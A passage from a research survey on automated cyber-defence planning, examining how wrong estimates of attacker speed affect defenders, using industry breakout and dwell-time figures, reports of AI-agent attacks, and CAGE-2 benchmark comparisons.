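Two systems from 2026 use language models to suggest what the attacker is doing. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to plan a recovery directly from logs and alerts. The system picks a likely attack tactic and predicts the type and priority of the next alerts. If the real alerts differ, a larger model, GPT-5.2, revises the choice of tactic and the system plans again. This is much like the cycle of conjecture and update in COL, except that a language model replaces Bayes' rule. On published incident logs, the system recovered up to 23 percent faster than large general-purpose models. But the prompt tells GPT-5.2 to choose only from a given list of tactics, which may still omit the real one.

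In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026), a language model infers the whole sequence of attack actions and their targets, and the system tests this inference by replaying the sequence in a digital twin with 33 components. The system then compares the machines affected, privileges gained, alerts triggered and paths opened in the replay with those in the real incident. If they differ, the model receives a list of the differences and revises its answer once.

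The researchers ran the inference 20 times for each of three attacks. The first two columns of results below show accuracy averaged over the actions in each attack.

| Attacker | Actions identified before replay | Actions identified after replay | Successful recoveries | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 60% | 90% | 72% |
| Experienced | 76% | 87% | 88% | 67% |
| Expert | 100% | 100% | 86% | 60% |

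Most of the improvement for the experienced attacker came from a single action, a privilege escalation that the model identified in 15 percent of runs before the replay and 65 percent after it. Replay therefore does catch some mistakes the model makes without it. It is less clear that replay explains the recovery rates, which were highest for the novice even though the model identified the novice's actions least accurately. Something other than knowing the attack probably limits recovery. A recovery also counts as successful only if its commands work in the digital twin, so the rates provide little evidence about recovery where the twin differs from the real network.

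This check does not test the attacker's speed, because the inferred attack is an ordered list of actions without durations and the comparison with the incident does not include timing. An intruder who waited six hours and one who worked steadily could both pass. The planning model also assumes that a safe machine stays safe during the recovery, although planning alone took between 80 and 107 minutes. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* does let the attack spread during the recovery, using a graph with a probability for each attack step, but someone has to supply those probabilities, which represent the attacker's speed.

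## Is attacker speed fixed, drifting or chosen by the attacker?

Every approach requires someone to supply a speed, a range of speeds or a prior over speeds, and which of these works best depends on how real intruders behave. If they keep a stable pace, past intrusions give a usable estimate and learning can correct the remaining error. If they choose their pace after studying the defender, averages over past intrusions are of little use and worst-case planning looks better. If speeds drift from year to year, old estimates and priors become outdated.

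Nobody publishes $q$. Security companies publish elapsed times instead, and most of the figures below come from firms that sell protection against fast attackers.

### Four clocks

Breakout time is the time between an intruder getting into his first machine and moving to another. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025, with the fastest case taking 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's earlier averages.

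*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports dwell time, hand-off time and time to exploit, based on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. Hand-off time is how long after a break-in the intruder passes access to a second group. Time to exploit runs from the release of a fix for a flaw to the first attack that uses the flaw. The 2015 dwell time comes from the 2016 edition of the report.

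| Measure | Earlier figures | 2025 | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (average) | 1 h 58 min (2018 report), 48 min (2024) | 29 min | 27 seconds |
| Dwell time (median) | 146 days (2015), 11 days (2024) | 14 days | nearly 400 days |
| Hand-off time (median) | over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | |
| Time to exploit (mean) | | −7 days | |

The last figure is negative because attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists. It covers only flaws that have been exploited. For those flaws, a defender who starts counting when the fix appears is a week late on average.

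A less obvious bias in average breakout time is that it leaves out intruders whom defenders stop on their first machine. Suppose intruders took 48 minutes on average in both years, with a constant chance of moving to a second machine at any moment, but in the second year responders stopped everyone who hadn't moved within 80 minutes. The recorded average would fall to about 29 minutes although no intruder had sped up. This probably isn't the main cause of the reported fall, because other firms' figures moved the same way. Columbus quotes Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, whose fastest cases went from first access to stolen data in 72 minutes, four times as fast as a year earlier. But the fastest cases are weak evidence of a trend, since a firm that investigates more intrusions will tend to find faster ones.

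Dwell time depends on the defender as much as on the intruder. Mandiant (2026) links the 2025 rise in dwell time to intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often on devices that lack standard monitoring. Dwell-time figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovers. Kutscher adds that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days and so cannot trace how a longer intrusion began.

Dwell time is therefore a bad substitute for speed. In 2025 the median dwell time rose by 27 percent while breakouts became 65 percent faster. A defender who fitted $q$ to dwell time would have lowered it that year, when the faster breakouts meant it should have been raised.

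### From minutes to $q$

Breakout time is the closest of the four to the running example's second step, from inside to the asset. If the intruder has a constant chance of moving at any moment and takes $m$ hours on average, his chance of moving within an hour is

$$q=1-e^{-1/m}$$

An average of 48 minutes gives an hourly $q$ of 0.71, and 29 minutes gives 0.87. Both are far above the 0.05 and 0.20 used so far, and hourly steps are too coarse for intruders this fast. If each of the attacker's two steps took 29 minutes on average, he would complete both within an hour 61 percent of the time, but the example allows at most one step an hour.

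A shorter time step fixes this. If each step lasts 2.4 minutes and the penalties stay the same, the 2024 average corresponds to $q=0.05$ and the 2025 average to $q=0.083$. The 8-step schedule would then require rebuilding a server every 19 minutes, which nobody does, but the ratio between the speeds still carries over.

A defender who fitted his rate to the 2024 figure would forecast a cost of 0.268 per step and incur 0.469. The best schedule for the 2025 speed, a reset every 5 steps, costs 0.432, so his regret is only 0.037, or 9 percent, even though his forecast is badly wrong. This supports planning on the best estimate, as long as the speed stays close enough to it. His 8-step schedule keeps the cost below 0.5 up to a speed of 0.087, and a single year's change brought the speed close to that limit. If breakouts sped up by the same factor again, $q$ would reach 0.137 and the cost would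 be 0.879.

The average breakout was about four times as fast in the 2026 report as in the 2018 one, though the 2026 figure covers only criminals, so the two averages may not describe the same mix of attackers. The two intruders in the running example differ by the same factor, and regret there was 52 percent. Updating the estimate every year can keep it accurate enough despite this drift, but an estimate left unchanged in a configuration file since 2018 would be too far off.

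Updating the model's attacker speed every year may get harder, because CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a metric. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, told a conference "There's no gap left to measure", and that the company's executives haven't agreed on a replacement.

### Do waiting times look geometric?

The published average doesn't show how breakout times are distributed, but the fastest recorded time gives some evidence. If breakout times were exponential with a mean of 29 minutes, about 1 in 65 would be shorter than the 27-second record, and 200 intrusions would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that short. CrowdStrike has probably timed more than 200, so very short breakouts seem to be rarer than a constant rate implies. A mixture of fast and slow intruders doesn't explain this, since mixing makes very short breakouts more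 common. More likely, moving to a second machine takes some minimum time. That departure from the geometric model is small, because half a minute is short compared with the 29-minute average.

Dwell times depart much further from a single rate. If every intrusion had the same constant chance of discovery and the median were 14 days, only 1 in 420 would last longer than 122 days. Yet 122 days is the median for espionage and for cases where North Korean workers get themselves hired under false identities. Under the single rate, about 1 intrusion in 400 million would last at least 400 days. With a median of 122 days, about 1 in 10 would.

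So the population contains at least two kinds of intruder, and a mixture of constant rates isn't memoryless. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of intrusions have a median of 122 days and the rest are short enough to keep the overall median at 14 days. An intruder still undetected after 60 days then has a 70 percent chance of being one of the slow ones. Each further week without detection makes it more likely that he will stay hidden for months.

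These waits end at discovery rather than at the attacker's next move, so they don't give a value for $q$. They do favour a planner with a short list of attacker types. Unlike a single best estimate, such a list can represent the mixture while keeping a constant rate for each type.

The change in hand-off times is a harder problem for every planner that keeps its old model. The median fell from over 8 hours to 22 seconds, a factor of more than 1,300, which no plausible increase in working speed would produce. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. This reorganisation removed the wait. A defender who had modelled the hand-off as a separate stage would do better to delete the stage than to re-estimate its rate. A learner whose candidate rates ran from 0.01 to 0.50 an hour wouldn't have the true rate among them. Under the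 fourth position, we should expect surprises of this kind.

### What AI agents changed in 2026

Most of this speedup came before AI agents carried out much of the attacking. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, has called the 27-second breakout "human speed with better tools".

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes NCSC officials on how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers can now work, though the officials stress that none of the attacks are novel. Only three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber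 chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly found flaws.

The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), describes AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order, as *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains.) The FBI lists "higher speed decisions" among the signs of an AI agent, but neither agency gives a rate.

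If the attacks are familiar and only their pace is new, the defender's model has the right stages but the wrong values for how fast the attacker moves through them. This is the mildest form of misspecification, and both estimation and learning can correct it if the data arrive soon enough.

Some individual attacks have been timed. In July, Amazon caught an agent in a honeypot, a decoy system built to be attacked, and Columbus reports that the agent completed a full attack in 12 minutes 42 seconds. Johnson reports that another agent took 90 minutes to find its first way into an Argentine healthcare organisation. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert about an attack tool that some intruders used to go from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a 10-hour breach that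 would previously have taken weeks, and *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a weeks-long cloud attack cut to 72 hours.

These times cover different spans, so they can't be averaged. The 10-hour breach happens to match the fast intruder in the running example, who needs 10 hours on average for his two steps at $q=0.20$. If the same work once took two weeks, $q$ was then about 0.006.

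The sample is also unrepresentative. A honeypot has nobody defending it, and slow attacks don't make the news. CrowdStrike could watch the agents in Argentina, and those of three other attackers, because the people running them had left their tools in open directories, so careful attackers are presumably missing. A worst-case planner can use cases like these to set the top of the speed range, but they aren't enough for a Bayesian to estimate how common such intruders are.

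The share of fast intruders is also changing quickly. By its October report, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many AI-run intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half, though some of the increase may come from looking harder. If fast intruders made up 20 percent of the total in the spring and then tripled in number while the number of slow ones stayed the same, their share would rise to 43 percent, and the best fixed schedule in the running example would go from 5 hours to 3. After six months, a defender who kept the 5-hour schedule would pay 7 percent more than necessary, even though the prior had been exactly right in the spring.

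Faster attackers are also easier to detect, at least for now. Columbus quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers as saying that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, against dozens for a person at a keyboard. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC finds this activity noisy and easy to detect. In the running example, the fast intruder became less likely than the slow one to reach the asset once its alert rate was 4.75 times as high. An AI agent issuing perhaps 25 times as many commands as a person might well exceed that rate, so the fastest intruder might no longer be the worst case. Noise also helps a defender who is learning, because he can tell from the alerts which kind of attacker he faces. But the NCSC warns that both advantages could disappear if future tools "prioritise stealth".

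None of this helps a defender who can't act in time. When AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September, its volunteers detected them in 19 minutes on average, but then took 19 hours to begin responding and another nine to contain the attack. With a response that slow, an error of a few minutes in the planner's timing would have made no difference.

### Do intruders slow down on purpose?

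Kutscher describes a "clear divergence in adversary pacing". Criminal groups go for immediate impact, while espionage groups aim to stay as long as possible and deliberately settle on devices that lack monitoring. Attackers therefore partly choose their pace, as the worst-case school maintains, but these groups seem to choose it to suit their purpose. The school's argument requires the stronger assumption that an intruder adjusts his pace to the particular defender's schedule.

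An intruder who stays a long time may still have advanced quickly. A spy may reach the mail server on the first day and read the mail for a year. In the running example, this spy is a fast intruder with a long dwell time, and the defender loses the asset as early as he would to a ransomware gang.

The clearest reaction to a defender in these records comes from Argentina, where, according to Columbus, an AI agent switched tactics 29 seconds after the network's controls blocked its first attempt. The agent was certainly watching the defence, but it responded by quickly trying again rather than waiting. None of the figures above show Kreidl's strategic attacker, who goes quiet when he expects monitoring to be most intense.

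The absence of intruders who deliberately slow down from incident records isn't strong evidence that they don't exist. Those who succeed in avoiding detection this way are never found, so the records will always undercount them. A defender with a great deal to lose can therefore reasonably keep a worst-case plan, though he would be relying on this argument without measurements to support it.

Better data could settle much of this. We could separate drift from selection if vendors published whole distributions instead of averages, broke them down by stage and kind of attacker, and included intruders stopped before they moved. To find out whether intruders adapt, we would need to vary the defence and see whether their pace changes. Simulations can't show this, because a programmer decides how the simulated attackers react.

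Red teams, whom organisations hire to attack them, could help test whether attackers change speed in response to monitoring. The organisation would raise visible monitoring during randomly chosen periods and log when the team advances. If the team normally advances in 5 percent of hours and halves its pace when it sees more monitoring, about 900 hours with raised monitoring and 900 without would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. That is about 34 two-step intrusions, or rather more if each team has its own habits, which a large security company could manage. The teams would have to care about being caught as much as a real intruder does, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

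## What tests against unfamiliar attackers show

Simulations can measure how much worse a defender does against an attacker it didn't prepare for, though they can't show how real attackers pace themselves. Researchers have built many automated defenders for simulated networks, but few have then tested them against a different attacker, and even fewer have changed only the attacker's speed.

### Two attackers in CAGE-2

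The most widely used benchmark is CAGE-2, on which Hammar and Li tested MOBAL. Researchers have tried more than 35 methods on it. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) formally models it as a POMDP with 11 machines in three zones and about $10^{39}$ states. The intruder starts among the office computers and tries to shut down the main server in the innermost zone. Each side takes one action per step. The defender receives a penalty of 1 for restoring a machine, 0.1 or 1 per step for each compromised machine, depending on its zone, and another 10 per step while the main server is down.

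The benchmark has two scripted attackers. B-LINE already has the layout and heads straight for the main server, while MEANDER explores one zone at a time and tries to take over every machine there before moving on. They only roughly represent a fast and a slow intruder, since MEANDER arrives later because it takes a longer route, not because it works more slowly. MEANDER also compromises more machines and triggers different alerts, so a defender that confuses the two will be wrong about the route as well as the arrival time.

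The table gives average costs over 100 steps for three defenders. CARDIFF, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, ranks first on the public leaderboard. Le and Stadler also used reinforcement learning, but their network acts on a state sampled from the belief. The third defender, from *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024), searches ahead for 30 seconds before each action.

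| Defender | Cost against B-LINE | Cost against MEANDER |
|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF | 13.8 | 16.6 |
| Le and Stadler | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Tree search | 13.3 | 16.1 |

Which attacker does more damage depends on the defender. MEANDER does more damage against CARDIFF and the tree search, while B-LINE does slightly more against Le and Stadler's defender. A worst-case planner therefore couldn't just prepare for the attacker that arrives sooner.

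Le and Stadler trained a separate defender for each attacker, with four random seeds, and ran 100 episodes for each score. They didn't test either defender against the other attacker, so their scores show how well a defender can do against the attacker it was trained against, but not how much worse it does against a different one.

Regret measured against the best known score can be too low, because someone may later find a better one. Hammar and colleagues measured regret this way. A year later, Le and Stadler lowered the cost against MEANDER from about 16 to 11.6, so any regret calculated for 100 steps against the older reference was at least 4 too low.

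Le and Stadler's belief tracker might not work at all against an attacker it doesn't assume. It simulates the assumed attacker repeatedly until it has collected enough simulated states that produce exactly the signals the defender received. If it simulates B-LINE but the real attacker is MEANDER, which scans a machine that B-LINE never touches, no simulated state would match and the procedure as written would never finish. A pause by the real attacker could have the same effect, because the assumed attacker acts at every step. Liu and Tahvildari's particle filter ran out of samples for the same reason. The obvious fix is to include some simulated attackers who take other routes or sometimes wait.

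Hammar and colleagues also list scores against an opponent who is equally likely to be B-LINE or MEANDER. These are almost certainly averages of the scores against each opponent, so they probably don't test how the tree search performs when the attacker is unknown. At all 21 combinations of search time and episode length, the tree search's mixed score equals the average of its two separate scores, to within rounding. Independent runs wouldn't agree so closely, since the scores vary by up to several points between seeds.

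Such an average can't measure how much worse a defender does when he doesn't know which attacker he faces. If the planner's simulator contained the right attacker in each separate test, the defender always knew, so the average includes no uncertain defender. If the simulator contained both attackers, the defender never knew, and there is no informed defender to compare him with.

### A changed network

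Hammar and colleagues tested one real mismatch by shuffling the layout of two zones at the start of every episode, using B-LINE and three random seeds. CARDIFF's cost rose from 13.7 to 429, with a standard deviation of 167. At most 100 of that can come from restoring machines, because the defender acts once per step and each restore adds 1. The rest must come from compromised machines and outages. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the trained strategy had overfitted to its training network.

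The tree search scored 13.32 on the shuffled networks, with a standard deviation of 0.18, the same as on the original. A simpler version of the search also had the same figures in both tests. The researchers regard both searches as unaffected by the layout, and they probably carried these numbers over instead of measuring them again.

Even if the score is right, it doesn't show that the search tolerates a wrong model. The algorithm needs a simulator of the network. If that simulator had the new layout, the search was planning with a correct model while CARDIFF was using a strategy for the old layout. The comparison then supports replanning with a corrected model, which is useful only to a defender who knows what has changed. A network's owner can usually find out its layout but can't look up an intruder's speed.

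The thirtyfold increase in cost is also a poor guide to the harm from getting the attacker's speed wrong. A policy trained on one layout has learned which machines matter, so it may protect the wrong ones after a shuffle. Assuming the wrong speed instead causes a policy to protect the right machines at the wrong times.

### Mechanics and strategy

The difference between a new network and a new attacker has a mathematical form in Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *CyberWorld*. They split the transition model into the network's mechanics, $M$, and the attacker's strategy, $\pi$:

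$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_x M(s'\mid s,a,x)\,\pi(x\mid s)$$

Here $x$ is the attacker's action, and the state $s$ includes whatever the attacker believes. The mechanics cover what each action does, such as how often a given break-in method works. A new attacker brings a new $\pi$, but $M$ stays the same. If $\varepsilon_M$ and $\varepsilon_\pi$ are the largest errors in the two parts, each measured as half the L1 distance, then

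$$\text{regret}\le\frac{4\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\varepsilon_M+\varepsilon_\pi)$$

This bound has the same form as that of Ross and colleagues, except that the model error is split into two parts, and it is just as loose. With the discount factor used in training (0.997) and the simulator's largest reward (5,000), a total error of one percentage point gives a bound on regret of 22 million, although no policy can gain or lose more than about 1.7 million in total.

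The split is more useful than the bound because attacker speed has a component on each side of it. Suppose half of all attempts to advance succeed. An intruder who tries in 10 percent of hours then has $q=0.05$, and one who tries in 40 percent has $q=0.20$. The defender can hire a red team to measure the success rate on his own network before any intrusion, and then has to estimate only how often this intruder tries. But if the intruder brings better tools, the success rate also changes, and the earlier measurement is no longer accurate.

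Masukawa and colleagues present the split as an idealised analysis, and their system doesn't learn the two parts separately. They also trained every defender from scratch against the attacker it then faced, so nobody yet knows how much of what CyberWorld learns would transfer to a different attacker.

CyberWorld learns a model of the network and trains a defender inside it. The experiments measured how many steps a new defender, trained from scratch, needed before it first beat a simple fixed rule. They ran in CyberWheel, a simulator where the defender deploys decoys, with four scripted attackers and three seeds for the main comparisons. On a network of 15 machines, the version of CyberWorld that represents the network as a graph needed between 3,600 and 15,750 steps on average, depending on the attacker. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't learn such a model, needed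 more than 2 million steps or never beat the rule.

An episode lasts 50 steps, so even the shortest of these averages equals 72 complete attacks. A simulator can easily run that many, but they can't happen within one intrusion. Even after the graph version first beat the rule, it did so again in only 30 to 49 percent of later episodes.

In one illustrated episode, CyberWorld received four steps of observations and then predicted the rest. It preserved the rough state of the network but could keep predicting that a machine was quiet after the attacker had reached it. A planner that assumes too slow an intruder makes the same kind of error. Masukawa and colleagues note that their policies still learned to beat the rule, so a defender may be able to act well on forecasts that get the timing wrong. The CSLE test also suggests this, since prediction errors were large but the real cost changed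 little.

### Training against too strong an opponent

An older study, *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024), appears to count against worst-case planning. The researchers trained two defenders on simulated networks of 50 machines, using a modified version of the YAWNING-TITAN simulator. One practised against an attacker who could see everything the defender saw, and the other against an attacker who could see only the machines he held and their neighbours. After training each defender for 3,000 episodes, the researchers tested both for 500 episodes against each kind of attacker, and against a scripted attacker that neither had met.

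The optimistic defender, which trained against the weaker attacker, did better on average than the pessimistic one. Each did relatively better against the kind of attacker it trained on, and both did well against the unfamiliar scripted attacker. Galinkin and colleagues report the scores only in charts, but they list how often each defender used each action. Restoring machines, the most expensive action, made up 42 percent of the pessimistic defender's actions and 33 percent of the optimistic defender's. At the listed costs, the pessimistic defender's average action cost 8.5 percent more.

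This isn't strong evidence against the worst-case school. The pessimistic defender's training got stuck on a policy that limited its losses instead of learning to win, and training it for up to 10,000 episodes made its results worse. An exact solver wouldn't have had that problem. The defender also prepared for a single, very strong attacker, while a robust planner prepares for a whole range of attackers. In Keith's test with network monitors, planning for the whole range of values worked better than planning for the most pessimistic value.

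The study supports a narrower warning that a designer who can't solve the worst-case problem shouldn't assume practice against the strongest opponent is a safe substitute. It provides little evidence about speed, because the two attackers differed in what they could see.

### One wrong number, seen from the other side

*POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) reports the cleanest test of a wrong speed, though with the roles reversed. The planner carries out authorised security tests, and the unknown is how quickly the network's defender undoes its work. This reaction speed is a single number, the probability per step that the defender changes a given part of the network back.

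Schwartz and colleagues planned with 20 values of this number, from 0 to 0.95, and ran 1,000 simulations for each value and opponent in two small scenarios. Against an opponent who acted at random, performance stayed fairly constant up to a value of about 0.5 and then fell more quickly. With no opponent, the correct value was 0, but assuming 0.45 made little difference in one scenario and caused a slow decline in performance in the other. Above 0.5, the planner became too cautious and kept repeating actions to guard against changes that hadn't happened.

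A planner that assumed a reaction speed of 0 did much worse whenever an opponent was present. So the planner needed to allow for the opponent's reactions, but an estimate of their speed that was several times too high or too low made little difference. A version that learned the speed during the task did about as well as the best fixed value against active opponents, and slightly worse when there was no opponent. This comparison favours the fixed value, because the researchers chose it separately for each opponent after seeing the results.

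The second scenario also included a planner that was given one opponent's strategy and, at every step, that opponent's next action. It did best against that opponent. It did worse against the random opponent than the planners given only a rough number, because it still planned for the first opponent's strategy.

These results favour planning on a rough estimate, but a wrong estimate is riskier for a network defender. In the second scenario, the planner learns after every action whether it succeeded, so a wrong assumption doesn't mislead it for long, whereas the defender in the running example gets only ambiguous alerts. The study's opponents also didn't change parts of the network at a constant rate, so no assumed rate was exactly right except where there was no opponent, but planning with a crude model of the opponent still worked better than planning with none.

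### Which tests isolate speed

The next table lists these studies alongside the relevant tests from earlier sections. It leaves out Le and Stadler's study and CyberWorld, which had no mismatch.

| Test | What the planner had wrong | Speed alone? | Kinds of planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSLE | chance that an intrusion begins | only its start | trained for one value |
| Liu and Tahvildari | attack rate | yes | best estimate |
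| Conjectural Online Learning | chance that an attack succeeds | yes, but without the resulting loss | learner without the true value |
| KazemiNajafabadi and Imani | entry points or routes | no | best estimate, worst case |
| Hammar and colleagues | network layout | no | trained policy, tree search |
| Galinkin and colleagues | attacker's knowledge | no | trained on strong or weak attacker |
| Schwartz and colleagues | defender's reaction speed | yes, with roles reversed | best estimate, learning |

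None of these studies varies attacker speed alone across all four kinds of planner, so they don't show how the remedies rank. The largest recovery, from 429 to 13 on the shuffled networks, probably came from a planner that had the correct model. Where the planner lacked the correct model, KazemiNajafabadi and Imani's robust policy limited the damage from a wrong route, and Schwartz and colleagues' learner matched a well-chosen estimate of speed. Nobody has compared those two remedies directly.

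### From simulators to real networks

CAGE-2 fixes the attacker's speed relative to the defender's by giving each side one action per step, so the defender can always respond to one move before the next. Real defenders can take many hours to respond, as the Dutch volunteers did.

Even an automated defender may fall behind a fast attacker while it searches for its next action. Raising the tree search's time per action from 0.05 to 5 seconds cut its cost from 25.1 to 13.2 against B-LINE, but only from 18.3 to 16.5 against MEANDER. The simulator pauses during the search, but an AI agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour would issue two in those 5 seconds. The comparison is rough, because one command isn't the same as one CAGE-2 action, but it suggests that a benchmark should count search time against the defender.

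Alerts are also more reliable in the simulator than in practice. In Le and Stadler's model, the detector raises an alarm only when the attacker tries to break in, but Galinkin and colleagues cite surveys in which 20 to 32 percent of alerts are false. Assuming the wrong attacker speed does more harm when alerts are weak evidence, so a defender that copes with this error in CAGE-2 might not cope with it when using ordinary alerts.

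Few researchers have tested their methods outside a simulator. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* reports that none of the earlier CAGE-2 methods it compares against had been evaluated on a testbed. Its own testbed runs eight copies of a service on physical servers, with real attacks and 30-second time steps. The researchers fitted the alert probabilities to measurements from this system, which removes one source of error. But they launched the attacks themselves, so they controlled how fast the attacks proceeded. They do not analyze what happens when the model is wrong, and they assume that someone updates it after major changes.

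### An experiment that would settle more

A decisive test would change only the attacker's speed. CAGE-2 could provide one with a small modification. At each step, the scripted attacker would take its next action with probability $p$ and otherwise wait. Its route, its tools and the alerts from each action would stay the same. The present benchmark has $p=1$. Values of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 would give slower attackers, and two actions per step would give a faster one.

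Every planner should use the same search method, so that they differ only in how they treat speed. The first would assume a speed of 1/2. The second, a worst-case planner, would search with the most damaging prior over speeds of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The third, a Bayes-adaptive planner, would start with equal probabilities on those three speeds and learn from the alerts. The fourth would use Conjectural Online Learning with the same three speeds and also check for signals that none of them explains well. No planner's assumptions would include the slowest or fastest true speed.

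The comparison also needs a defender that knows the true speed, as the reference for regret, and one that restores machines on a fixed schedule. Testing every defender at five true speeds gives 30 combinations. Le and Stadler's scores against B-LINE have a mean cost of 12.8 and a standard deviation of 3.1. With that much variation, 90 episodes per combination would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference between two planners at the 5 percent significance level. The resulting 2,700 episodes would take about 16 days on one computer at 5 seconds per action. Badly mismatched planners will probably vary more and need extra episodes, and finding the most damaging prior would add computing time.

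If the planner that knows the speed barely beats the one that assumes 1/2, the choice between the four schools hardly matters on this network. If it wins clearly, the timing of the losses matters, because a learner that ends the episode with the right speed may have lost the main server before finding it, and the total for the episode would not show why.

The same planners should then face an attacker who alternates between waiting and rushing, and another who goes quiet after each restore, because only these tests cover the claims about changing and strategic speeds. A second version of the tests should add false alarms at a realistic rate, because CAGE-2's clear alerts favour the learner.

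On a testbed with 30-second steps, the 2,700 episodes would take 94 days. It would make sense to repeat only the combinations where the planners differ most, with time still passing while the planners compute.
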